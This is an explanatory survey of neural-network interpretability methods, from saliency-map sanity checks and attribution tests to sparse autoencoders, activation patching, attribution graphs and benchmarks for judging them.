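A saliency map can look convincing while showing little about the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the input. They did this in 17 stages for Inception v3, an image classifier, and compared the map at each stage with the original. A map that depends on what the network learned should change a great deal as the weights are replaced.

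Plain gradients and GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer, passed the test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same map even when every weight was random. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without a trained network. Integrated gradients had mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomization because the method multiplies the gradient by the input, but the pattern of positive and negative scores lost its correlation with the original almost immediately.

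In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them with over 95% accuracy. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the network had learned nothing useful about digits.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later reported that these results depend on the data. On images built with several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation passed too.

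The result also depends on how researchers measure similarity, so a reader who sees only "passed" can't tell how much the map changed. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the maps that an image classifier produced before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which looks like a clear failure, but the top-scoring tenth of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of another classifier, VGG16. For one method, the ranking of pixels barely changed (a correlation of about 1.00), while SSIM, a measure of structural similarity, fell to around 0.5. *Playing the network backward* (2026) deliberately leaves SSIM out.

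Researchers still use the test, but as a minimum requirement. *GeoXplain* (2026) applies it to Aurora, a weather-forecasting model, and warns that passing does not establish scientific validity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist, treats the weight and label tests as necessary but not sufficient. For example, a method that used the weights only to seed a random-number generator would pass even though its maps would be worthless.

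### Deleting the highest-scored inputs

Another check is to delete the pixels with the highest scores and see how far accuracy falls. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) found a flaw in doing this without retraining the network. When they deleted 90% of each picture's pixels at random, ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. The network had never seen pictures like these, so the fall could be due more to their unfamiliarity than to the loss of important pixels.

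They therefore deleted pixels from the training pictures in the same way and trained five new networks from scratch for each setting. After retraining with a random 90% of pixels deleted, accuracy was 63.53%. A good attribution method should find more important pixels than random selection does, so deleting the pixels it picks should lower accuracy more.

| How the deleted 90% of pixels were chosen | ImageNet accuracy after retraining |
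|---|---|
| At random | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% |

Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than chance, partly because the ranking put strongly negative scores at the bottom. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores, so that only their size counted, the three methods did slightly better than chance. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages squared gradients over 15 noisy copies of the picture, did far better.

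This test also has a weakness, because the retrained network is not the one that produced the scores. The test measures how much information about the label remains in the altered pictures. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that even the shape of the deleted area can help the new network predict the label.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; presented at a conference workshop in 2026) shows how far this can distort the results. On photographs of birds, accuracy after retraining was 62.0% when 90% of the pixels were deleted at random, but 5.3% when a random rectangle of the same area was deleted. Neither deletion used any information about a network. Blurring a saliency map adds no such information either, yet it improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared seemed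 to remove whole objects, while the weaker methods removed scattered pixels, so some of its lead may come from the shape of what it deletes. A better result on this test does not by itself show that a map is more faithful to the original network.

### Attribution for language models

Text has no obvious baseline equivalent to a black image. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists four possible baselines for RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in masked words. They replace each token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it) with zeros, the mask token's embedding, the padding token's embedding or the average embedding. The choice affects how reliable the attribution scores are.

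*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful only if it meets two conditions. The scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone alters the input, and the model's training must have covered alterations of that kind. Most chatbots learned to predict the next token from intact text, with no words masked out, so an attribution tested by blanking out words in the prompt would fail the second condition even if its scores predicted the effect perfectly.

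Integrated gradients has a similar difficulty, because its path passes through embeddings that correspond to no real text. Sundararajan and colleagues found in 2017 that a baseline of zeros worked well for text. But in an example from *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), the method gave so much weight to the earliest tokens that it obscured "Columbia", the word that decided the meaning. The paper concludes that integrated gradients performs poorly on large language models for this reason.

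Researchers still check language-model attributions mainly by deletion. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) describes such tests on models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3. Blanking out the highest-scored tokens should make the original answer less likely, while blanking out everything else should leave it likely. The tests involve no retraining, so Hooker and colleagues' objection about unfamiliar inputs applies again. Some versions keep each token with a probability equal to its score. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a method can improve its result on these versions by giving higher scores on average, which keeps more of the text. It proposes correcting this by making every method keep the same expected amount.

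Attribution is also harder when a chatbot reasons in several steps before answering, because a word in the prompt may affect the answer only through an intermediate step. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence through those steps. On two sets of questions, this approach beat direct attribution in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average, though the comparisons again relied on altering the input.

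Models can also answer from memory. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026), removing the sentences an attribution method selected had a limited effect, because the models could produce plausible text from what they learned in training. A small effect is therefore weak evidence that the model ignored those sentences when they were present.

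### What a correct attribution leaves out

In the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), integrated gradients correctly gives x a score of 1 at x = 2. Increasing x slightly from there would not change the output, though someone might take the score to mean that it would. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this kind of mistake is hard to avoid, because integrated gradients and SHAP can do no better than random guessing on questions about how a model behaves near an input or whether it relies on a spurious feature. The paper recommends stating the question precisely and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it, which can work better than a complex attribution method. For instance, to learn whether a classifier needs a panda's eye patches, a researcher could paint over them in many photographs.

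Attribution also does not show what the network computed from the inputs. Suppose one network multiplies two numbers, x₁ × x₂, and another averages them, (x₁ + x₂)/2. With both inputs at 1 and baselines of 0, each network outputs 1, and integrated gradients and the Shapley calculation both give each input a score of 0.5. If x₂ drops to 0, the first network outputs 0 and the second outputs 0.5. The attributions were correct for both networks, but they did not show that the first needed both inputs and the second did not. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that integrated gradients does not address interactions between inputs or the logic a network uses.

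For the same reason, a correct map of the "gibbon" picture could not show whether the network was detecting ape fur or amplifying fine texture. To find that out, researchers have to examine the activations between the input and the output.

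## Finding features and circuits inside a network

Researchers who examine a network's activations usually work in four steps. They choose a behaviour they can score, find out what the network represents while producing it, find which components use those representations, and then change some activations to check whether the behaviour changes as predicted. The behaviour should be narrow enough to score, such as completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", rather than knowing geography in general. A suitable score is the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris", where a logit is the number a network gives a class or word before softmax.

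Much of this work now concerns transformers, the type of network behind chatbots. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers move information between tokens, and each layer contains several attention heads that copy different information. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) are layers of neurons that process each token's numbers separately. After the last layer, the network converts the residual stream into a logit for every token it could output next. Researchers try to find circuits, which are sets of connected components that together carry out one function.

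### Superposition

Interpreting neurons one by one rarely reveals what a layer represents, because most neurons in a language model are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. A network represents features, which are properties of the input, usually as directions in its activations, and in superposition these directions overlap. A layer with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, so some directions must overlap if the layer represents more features than that.

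*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in networks small enough to study completely. They compress M feature values, f, into N numbers, x, and then try to recover the original values:

x = Wf, f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

N is smaller than M, and each column of W is the direction of one feature. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the idea with three colours in two dimensions. Red, green and blue have directions of length 1, set 120 degrees apart, so the overlap (dot product) between any two is −0.5. If only red is present, with a value of 1, the readings before ReLU are 1 for red and −0.5 for each of the others. With b at zero, ReLU sets the negative readings to zero and the network recovers the colours exactly. If red and green are both present, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, the directions cancel and every reading is zero.

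Superposition therefore works well only when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. Features of text are often sparse. For example, very few sentences mention the Colosseum. But even when superposition works perfectly, the neurons are hard to interpret. If red lies along the first neuron's axis, that neuron has a value of 1 for red and −0.5 for both green and blue, while the second has 0 for red, 0.87 for green and −0.87 for blue. Neither neuron stands for a single colour, although the layer represents all three.

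In the researchers' trained toy models, the features formed regular shapes such as triangles, pentagons and tetrahedrons. A pentagon packs five features into two dimensions, so neighbouring directions overlap by about +0.31. This overlap produces false readings, called interference. ReLU does not remove positive false readings, so the network needs a b of about −0.31 to cancel them, which also lowers a correct reading from 1 to 0.69. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes this loss as a general side effect of suppressing interference.

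*Toy Models of Superposition* warned that it was "very unclear" how far these results apply to real networks. Later researchers found features with a more complicated geometry than a single direction. The methods below mostly assume that features are directions, so they may miss or distort features that are not.

### Linear probes

A probe tests whether activations contain a property that the researcher has chosen in advance. To find out where a model represents the country a landmark is in, a researcher runs it on many sentences about landmarks, saves the activations hₗ at layer ℓ, and labels each with the right country. The researcher then trains a small classifier on the saved activations, leaving the model itself unchanged. A linear probe has the form

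ŷ = g(Whₗ + b),

where W and b are the numbers the probe learns and g turns the result into a prediction. If the probe does well on landmarks that were not in its training data, the activations contain the country in a form that a weighted sum can read. Researchers have probed a wide variety of language models for grammatical and other properties, as Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes.

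A successful probe does not show that the model uses the property. Barez and colleagues note that the property may only be left over from earlier processing. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested this with artificial data in which the probed property was only noise for the network's task. Probes still detected it well above chance. Making the network's representations smaller reduced the probes' accuracy but left the network's accuracy on its own task about the same, which suggests that the larger networks had encoded information the task did not require.

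A probe may also learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model. A large classifier trained on the raw text, for example, could learn which country each landmark is in without the model. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) gives this as a reason to keep probes small, although *Probing the Probing Paradigm* found that larger probes were not always more accurate. One check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels. If it learns those equally well, its accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about the model.

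A probe's failure is ambiguous too, because the activations may contain the property in a form the probe can't detect. For example, a probe that only computes a weighted sum can't detect whether exactly one of two numbers is positive, though a slightly larger probe could. Probes also detect only properties that someone thought to look for, which seriously limits their use for discovering unexpected behaviour.

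### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for features without being given any labels. It rewrites an activation x as a list of feature values, a, and then reconstructs the activation from the list. A basic version has an encoder, a decoder and a loss:

a = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ aᵢ

The list a is usually much longer than x, and its length is the dictionary size. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The first part of the loss penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises feature values above zero, so most stay at zero. The researcher chooses λ to set the balance between the two penalties.

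The three colours show why the autoencoder needs the penalty. Their directions add up to zero, so an activation equal to 1 × red also equals 2 × red + 1 × green + 1 × blue. Both descriptions reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the values add up to 1 in the first and 4 in the second. The penalty therefore favours the first, which is correct if only red was present.

Training gives each feature a direction but no label, so researchers collect passages in which the feature is strongly active and look for what they have in common, or ask a language model to do so. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) warns that such labels are typically much too coarse to explain exactly when a feature is active. A feature labelled "Texas" might respond only to certain kinds of text about Texas, or respond weakly to something unrelated.

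Part of the reconstruction error comes from the penalty. If the true value of a feature is 1 and λ is 0.2, the loss is lowest when the autoencoder assigns it 0.9. Some newer versions reduce this shrinkage by using JumpReLU, which leaves values above a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Error also comes from concepts that the model represents but the dictionary has no feature for. Ameisen and colleagues call the missing part "dark matter". Even if it is small on average, it may contain the information that determines a particular answer.

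A larger dictionary can capture rarer concepts, but it may also split one feature into several. A small dictionary might have a single feature for Texas, while a larger one might have separate features for Texan cities and Texan law. Both descriptions may be reasonable, but a researcher who suppresses only one of the split features could wrongly conclude that the model does not use the concept of Texas. There is no agreed number of features, so the features found depend partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) object that circuits built from learned features may reflect the chosen abstraction as well as the model's real mechanism.

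### Activation patching

To learn whether a component uses what it represents, researchers have to intervene. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another and measures how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure, which looks like this with made-up scores:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect. Here the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in" and the corrupted prompt is "The Louvre is in". The score is the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris".
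2. Run the clean prompt and save its activations. Suppose the score is 3.0, which makes "Rome" about 20 times as probable as "Paris".
3. Run the corrupted prompt. Suppose the score is −1.0, so that "Paris" is now 2.7 times as probable as "Rome".
4. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation, such as the output of one MLP layer at the landmark's last token, with the saved clean one. Suppose the score rises to 2.0.
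5. Calculate how much of the difference the patch restored: (2.0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 3/4, or 75%.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for other layers and tokens.

The 75% may partly or wholly reflect computation in earlier layers, because those layers were also processing the clean prompt when the model computed the saved activation. This layer may simply pass on their results. Several components in a chain could each restore 75%, so the percentages from separate patches need not add up to 100%.

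The result also depends on what differs between the two prompts. Changing the Colosseum to the Louvre locates the components that deal with the landmark. Replacing the clean prompt with its Italian translation would locate those that represent the language. The comparison does not reveal components that do the same thing for both prompts, however important they are. In the landmark example, these could include whatever makes the model answer with a place.

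Heimersheim and Nanda call the version above denoising, because it puts clean activations into a corrupted run to see which are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run to see which are necessary to maintain it. The two methods can give different results. If component C works only when it gets clean signals from both A and B, restoring either one alone does nothing because the other is still corrupted, so denoising misses both. Noising finds both, since corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. If either signal is enough for C, denoising finds both A and B and noising misses them.

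*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the method for non-experts, takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information was elsewhere. The example of A and B shows that this is not always true, because A carries a signal that C needs but can use only with another signal.

Real models contain components that resemble the either-or case. When researchers disable certain attention heads, backup heads that normally contribute little take over part of the task. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backups compensated for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, disabling a head that normally adds 2.0 to the score would lower the score by only 0.6, and a researcher who didn't know about the backups would underestimate the head's contribution.

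Another way to disable a component is ablation, which replaces its activation with zero or with its average over many inputs. Ablation needs only one prompt but is less precise, because it removes everything the activation carries, including information unrelated to the Colosseum. It can also produce activations unlike any the network has in normal use. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching between two prompts for most purposes.

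To confirm a whole circuit, researchers corrupt everything outside it at once and check that the behaviour persists. They should test a wide range of prompts, since patching supports no conclusion about prompts unlike those tested. If the behaviour persists, the circuit is sufficient to produce it, but a smaller circuit might be sufficient too. Researchers can then use path patching, in which a patch affects only one later component, to learn whether one component acts on another directly or only through a third.

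### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Patching shows where a model's activations affect its output, but not what they mean. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic combine both kinds of information in an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that led to one output. They build it with a transcoder, which is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input. The transcoder's features can therefore stand in for the layer's neurons.

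Their version is a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to the output of their own layer and every later one:

aˡ = JumpReLU(W_encˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = Σₖ₌₁ˡ W_decᵏ→ˡ aᵏ

Here xˡ is the residual stream at layer l, aˡ holds the feature values there, and ŷˡ is the reconstruction of that layer's MLP output. As with a sparse autoencoder, training minimises the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. Letting features reach across layers makes the diagrams simpler. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a seven-step chain of features that all stood for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in the first layer. But if the model does build up the signal layer by layer, the simpler diagram hides this.

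Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder gives a model built from more readable parts, but it only approximates the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on an 18-layer research model, leaving out easy prompts, on which the original was at least 80% confident. With the largest transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the remaining prompts. To study a single prompt, they therefore add error nodes, which correct whatever the transcoder gets wrong, and copy the attention patterns from the original. The output then matches exactly, though the two models may still reach it differently.

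With those parts fixed, each arrow in the graph shows one feature's effect on another, and its value is the earlier feature's activation times the weight connecting the two. A feature with an activation of 2, connected by a weight of 0.5, adds 1 to its target. The sum of the incoming values determines whether the target becomes active. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program keeps only those that matter most for the output. This typically removes about nine-tenths of the features and error nodes but reduces the share of the behaviour explained by only 20%.

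In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, using a transcoder with 30 million features. The model completed one of their prompts, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It could have first worked out that Dallas is in Texas, or it could have memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin". The researchers grouped features with related meanings and found a path from "Dallas" to "Texas". "Texas" and "capital" then both led to "say Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut that bypassed "Texas", so the model was doing both.

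Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested the graph's predictions on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left "say a capital" almost unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model answered with something other than a capital. They also made a graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found the features for California. When they suppressed "Texas" in the original prompt and activated "California" instead, the model answered "Sacramento".

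The swap is the strongest of these tests. Suppressing features can disrupt a model in many ways, but after a swap the model produces the right capital for a different state, which is hard to explain unless later layers use the state to find the answer. Lindsey and colleagues also fixed their feature groups before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results. The swap does not show how much the shortcut contributes when nobody intervenes.

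The graphs have also revealed mechanisms that the researchers did not expect. For a couplet that ended in "rabbit", they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. They had assumed that Claude chose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line. A researcher using probes would have had to guess both what to look for and where.

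Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate is their own judgement, not a measured success rate. They published only successful cases, and they say that even in those they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Many of the failures involve attention, which the method copies without explaining. When asked which year the Second World War ended, the model chose "(B) 1945" from three options. The graph traced the answer to a feature for text following "(b)", but did not show how the model knew that 1945 was correct. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (July 2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues extended the graphs to explain attention patterns in terms of features. Gao and colleagues consider this progress, but say the results are still seldom simple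 because the computation is spread across many attention heads.

Unusual inputs also cause problems. When a user disguised a malware request with scrambled spelling and capital letters, the model refused, but almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal's source. Graphs also leave out inactive features, even when an answer depends on a feature being suppressed.

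Researchers outside Anthropic can now check the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for making attribution graphs of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Researchers from Anthropic and four other organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have since published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, an interpretability website.

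### Networks trained to be readable

The methods so far try to untangle a network after training. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained transformers that should be less tangled from the start. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each layer to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has so few connections that the network can't easily spread one concept over many neurons.

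The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they used a pruning algorithm to find the smallest set of components that could reach a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer, with every other component fixed at its average activation. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same overall loss. Performance fell sharply when the researchers deleted only the circuit, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

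One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In an early layer, one neuron is positive for any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model outputs. Gao and colleagues say they are confident in this account for the strings they tested.

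In another task, the model had to decide whether to close one list or two nested lists. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding text, and closes two lists if the average is high enough. Because an average is an unreliable way to count, the researchers predicted that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make the model close too many lists, and that a very long list would dilute the average and make it close too few. The model made both mistakes. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists, so the weakness was not specific to sparse training. The successful predictions are good evidence for the explanation, because the researchers had not used the misleading inputs to find the circuit.

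Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, and chose them because they looked simple. Each took a researcher about a day. They could interpret only part of the third, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of the same ability, and the researchers had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems.

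Gao and colleagues therefore also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two to correspond layer by layer, with "bridges" that translate activations from one to the other. In the sparse model, they changed the signal for a double quotation mark to the signal for a single one. When they translated this change into the dense model, it became much more likely to output a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. They call these results preliminary, but suggest that a sparse model trained only on a narrow and important behaviour, such as deception, might be practical to train.

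*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines whether people can understand single weights in weight-sparse networks. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, which is not the case in dense models. It also concludes that a large fraction of all weights are explainable, but that count includes the zeros, which are trivial to explain. The result for the nonzero weights is therefore more informative.

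### Reading words the model has not said

A further method shows activations as words. The older version, the logit lens, takes the residual stream at a middle layer and converts it straight into token scores, as if that layer were the last. It works less well in early layers, which represent information differently. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, corrects for this with what they call the Jacobian lens:

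Jₗ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t]

lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U norm(Jₗhₗ))

The derivative measures how a small change in the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t would affect the last layer at that token or a later one, t′. E is the average over positions and 1,000 prompts. W_U is the matrix the model uses to turn its final residual stream into logits, and norm rescales the numbers first. The output is a ranked list of words that the activation would tend to make the model say, now or later. Averaging over many prompts helps separate this general tendency from what the model is about to say in one particular text.

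On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer, in the middle layers of a Claude model. Each word in the lens has its own direction in the activations. When the researchers swapped the amounts along the "spider" and "ant" directions and changed nothing else, the answer changed from 8 to 6. In 50 prompts with a similar unspoken step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

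The "spider" direction might already contain some of the answer "8". To check this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer itself. Swapping the concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then retrieves the number of legs.

The lens directions active at any one time account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations, but they seem to matter more than that share suggests. The researchers built probes for the unspoken concepts without using the lens. They then split each probe's direction into a part that a few lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. Swapping the reproducible part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the remainder. The 28% fell to 6% when they also kept the remainder from influencing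 the lens directions in later layers.

Another experiment separates what a model represents from what it uses. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages. For the Spanish passages, "Spanish" was among the top words in the lens whether they asked which language a passage was in, asked for a famous author in that language, or had the model continue the text. They then swapped the representation of "Spanish" for that of "French". The model now said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A probe for the language would have succeeded in every case, and the model needs to know the language to continue the text, but the representation that the lens found affected only the first two tasks.

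The paper's title refers to a theory in neuroscience that information becomes consciously accessible when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the lens directions have a similar function, but take no position on whether models have subjective experience. The evidence that the lens can be used to read and change activations does not depend on this comparison. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an independent explanation of the work, reproduces a small example on an open model.

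The lens covers only concepts that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. In a test that used a single direction for several questions, such as a country's capital, language and continent, 76 of 192 swaps gave the predicted answer. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers without using these directions, or it may represent them along directions that do not match the number words. The swaps cannot distinguish between these explanations.

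## Checking whether an explanation is right and useful

When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Claude's internal "Texas" features with "California" ones and Claude answered "Sacramento", they confirmed an explanation of how the model answered one prompt. To compare methods, researchers need scores they can calculate for thousands of features or many circuits. Some scores measure how well features reconstruct activations and how accurate their labels are, while others measure whether a circuit reproduces a model's behaviour. Researchers also train a flaw into a model to see whether a tool helps people find it, and they compare interpretability tools with simpler methods for the same task. A method that does well on one of these tests can do badly on another.

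### Reconstruction, sparsity and labels

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers mostly judge sparse autoencoders by indirect measures. One is explained variance:

1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

Here x is an activation, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and E is an average over many activations. The result is 1 if every reconstruction is perfect and 0 if the reconstructions are no better than always guessing the average activation. Another measure, loss recovered, is based on how well the model predicts the next token when it has to run on the reconstruction:

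(H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

H_orig is the model's normal loss, H* is its loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ is its loss with the activation set to zero. If these were 2.0, 2.4 and 10.0, the loss recovered would be 7.6/8.0, or 95%. Researchers report either measure together with sparsity, the average number of features active at once.

An autoencoder can score perfectly on reconstruction and sparsity without explaining how the model works. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dictionary of unlimited size, which could have a separate feature for every possible activation. One active feature would then always give a perfect reconstruction.

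Researchers score the labels that a language model writes for features. The language model uses a feature's label to predict which of a new set of passages will activate the feature, and the score is the share it gets right. A high score shows that the label predicts when the feature is active, but not that the model being studied uses the feature.

SAEBench combines these measures with others, for a total of eight, and Karvonen and colleagues used it to test more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. One added test looks for feature absorption, a fault that the sparsity penalty encourages. Every pig is a mammal, so an autoencoder can represent a pig with one active feature instead of two if it learns "pig" and "mammal except pig" rather than "pig" and "mammal". A researcher who used the "mammal except pig" feature to detect mammals would miss the pigs without knowing it. Another test,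 RAVEL, checks whether changing a few features can make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving the local language as French.

Better reconstruction did not reliably come with better scores on other measures. The Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow features together, reconstructed activations slightly worse than some other designs but did best on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and label scores for all designs but worsened absorption for nearly all of them.

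In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether an autoencoder that reconstructs activations well has found the right features. They made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four autoencoder designs reached an explained variance of 71%, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common, but someone auditing a model for unusual behaviour would probably care more about the rare ones.

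They then trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some parts at or near their random starting values. These constrained versions scored 0.87 for labels and 0.73 for causal editing with RAVEL, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones. A label score near 0.9 is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features. The experiment does not show that ordinary autoencoders learn nothing, because the constrained versions were still partly trained. In one version, each feature's direction could move until its cosine similarity with its random starting direction fell to 0.8, which leaves room for a similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to the starting one.

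Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps by randomising a network's weights, and *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* applies a similar test to sparse autoencoders. In many settings, autoencoders for transformers with random weights had label and reconstruction scores similar to those of autoencoders for trained transformers. This can happen because the text itself has structure, so a feature that responds to one particular word can have an accurate label even when the network has learned nothing.

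Averaging label scores across features can also make an autoencoder look more interpretable than it is. Suppose 90 of its 100 features are rarely active and easy to label, while the other ten are active on almost every token and nobody can interpret them. The average score is high, but most of the activity remains unexplained. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest weighting each feature's score by how often the feature is active.

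Benchmark scores can also be noisy. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, which he co-authored, by running each test five times on the same autoencoder and changing only the random seed. In one test, targeted probe perturbation, researchers delete the features most relevant to one concept and check that probes for other concepts still work. At one common setting, the average score was 0.094, and two autoencoders' scores would have to differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to reliably tell them apart. At another setting, the score fell during training, as if training made the autoencoder worse. Chanin recommends dropping this test and a related one, spurious correlation removal.

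He also trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and on several others the best variant changed with each round of training. Four of the seven measured reconstruction. These measures are precise, but Korznikov and colleagues found that reconstruction scores can be high when most of the true features are missing. The best of the remaining measures was a version of sparse probing, which tests whether a classifier can recognise a concept from a handful of features. This version uses 113 datasets, up from five in the original.

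### Whether a circuit reproduces the behaviour

For a circuit, the usual measure is faithfulness. Researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and calculate how much of the behaviour survives. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, define it as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is a score such as the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris", N is the full network, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. In the Colosseum example the full network scored 3.0. If ablation means substituting activations from the Louvre prompt, ablating everything gives that prompt's score of −1.0. A circuit that scores 2.6 then has a faithfulness of 3.6/4.0, or 0.9.

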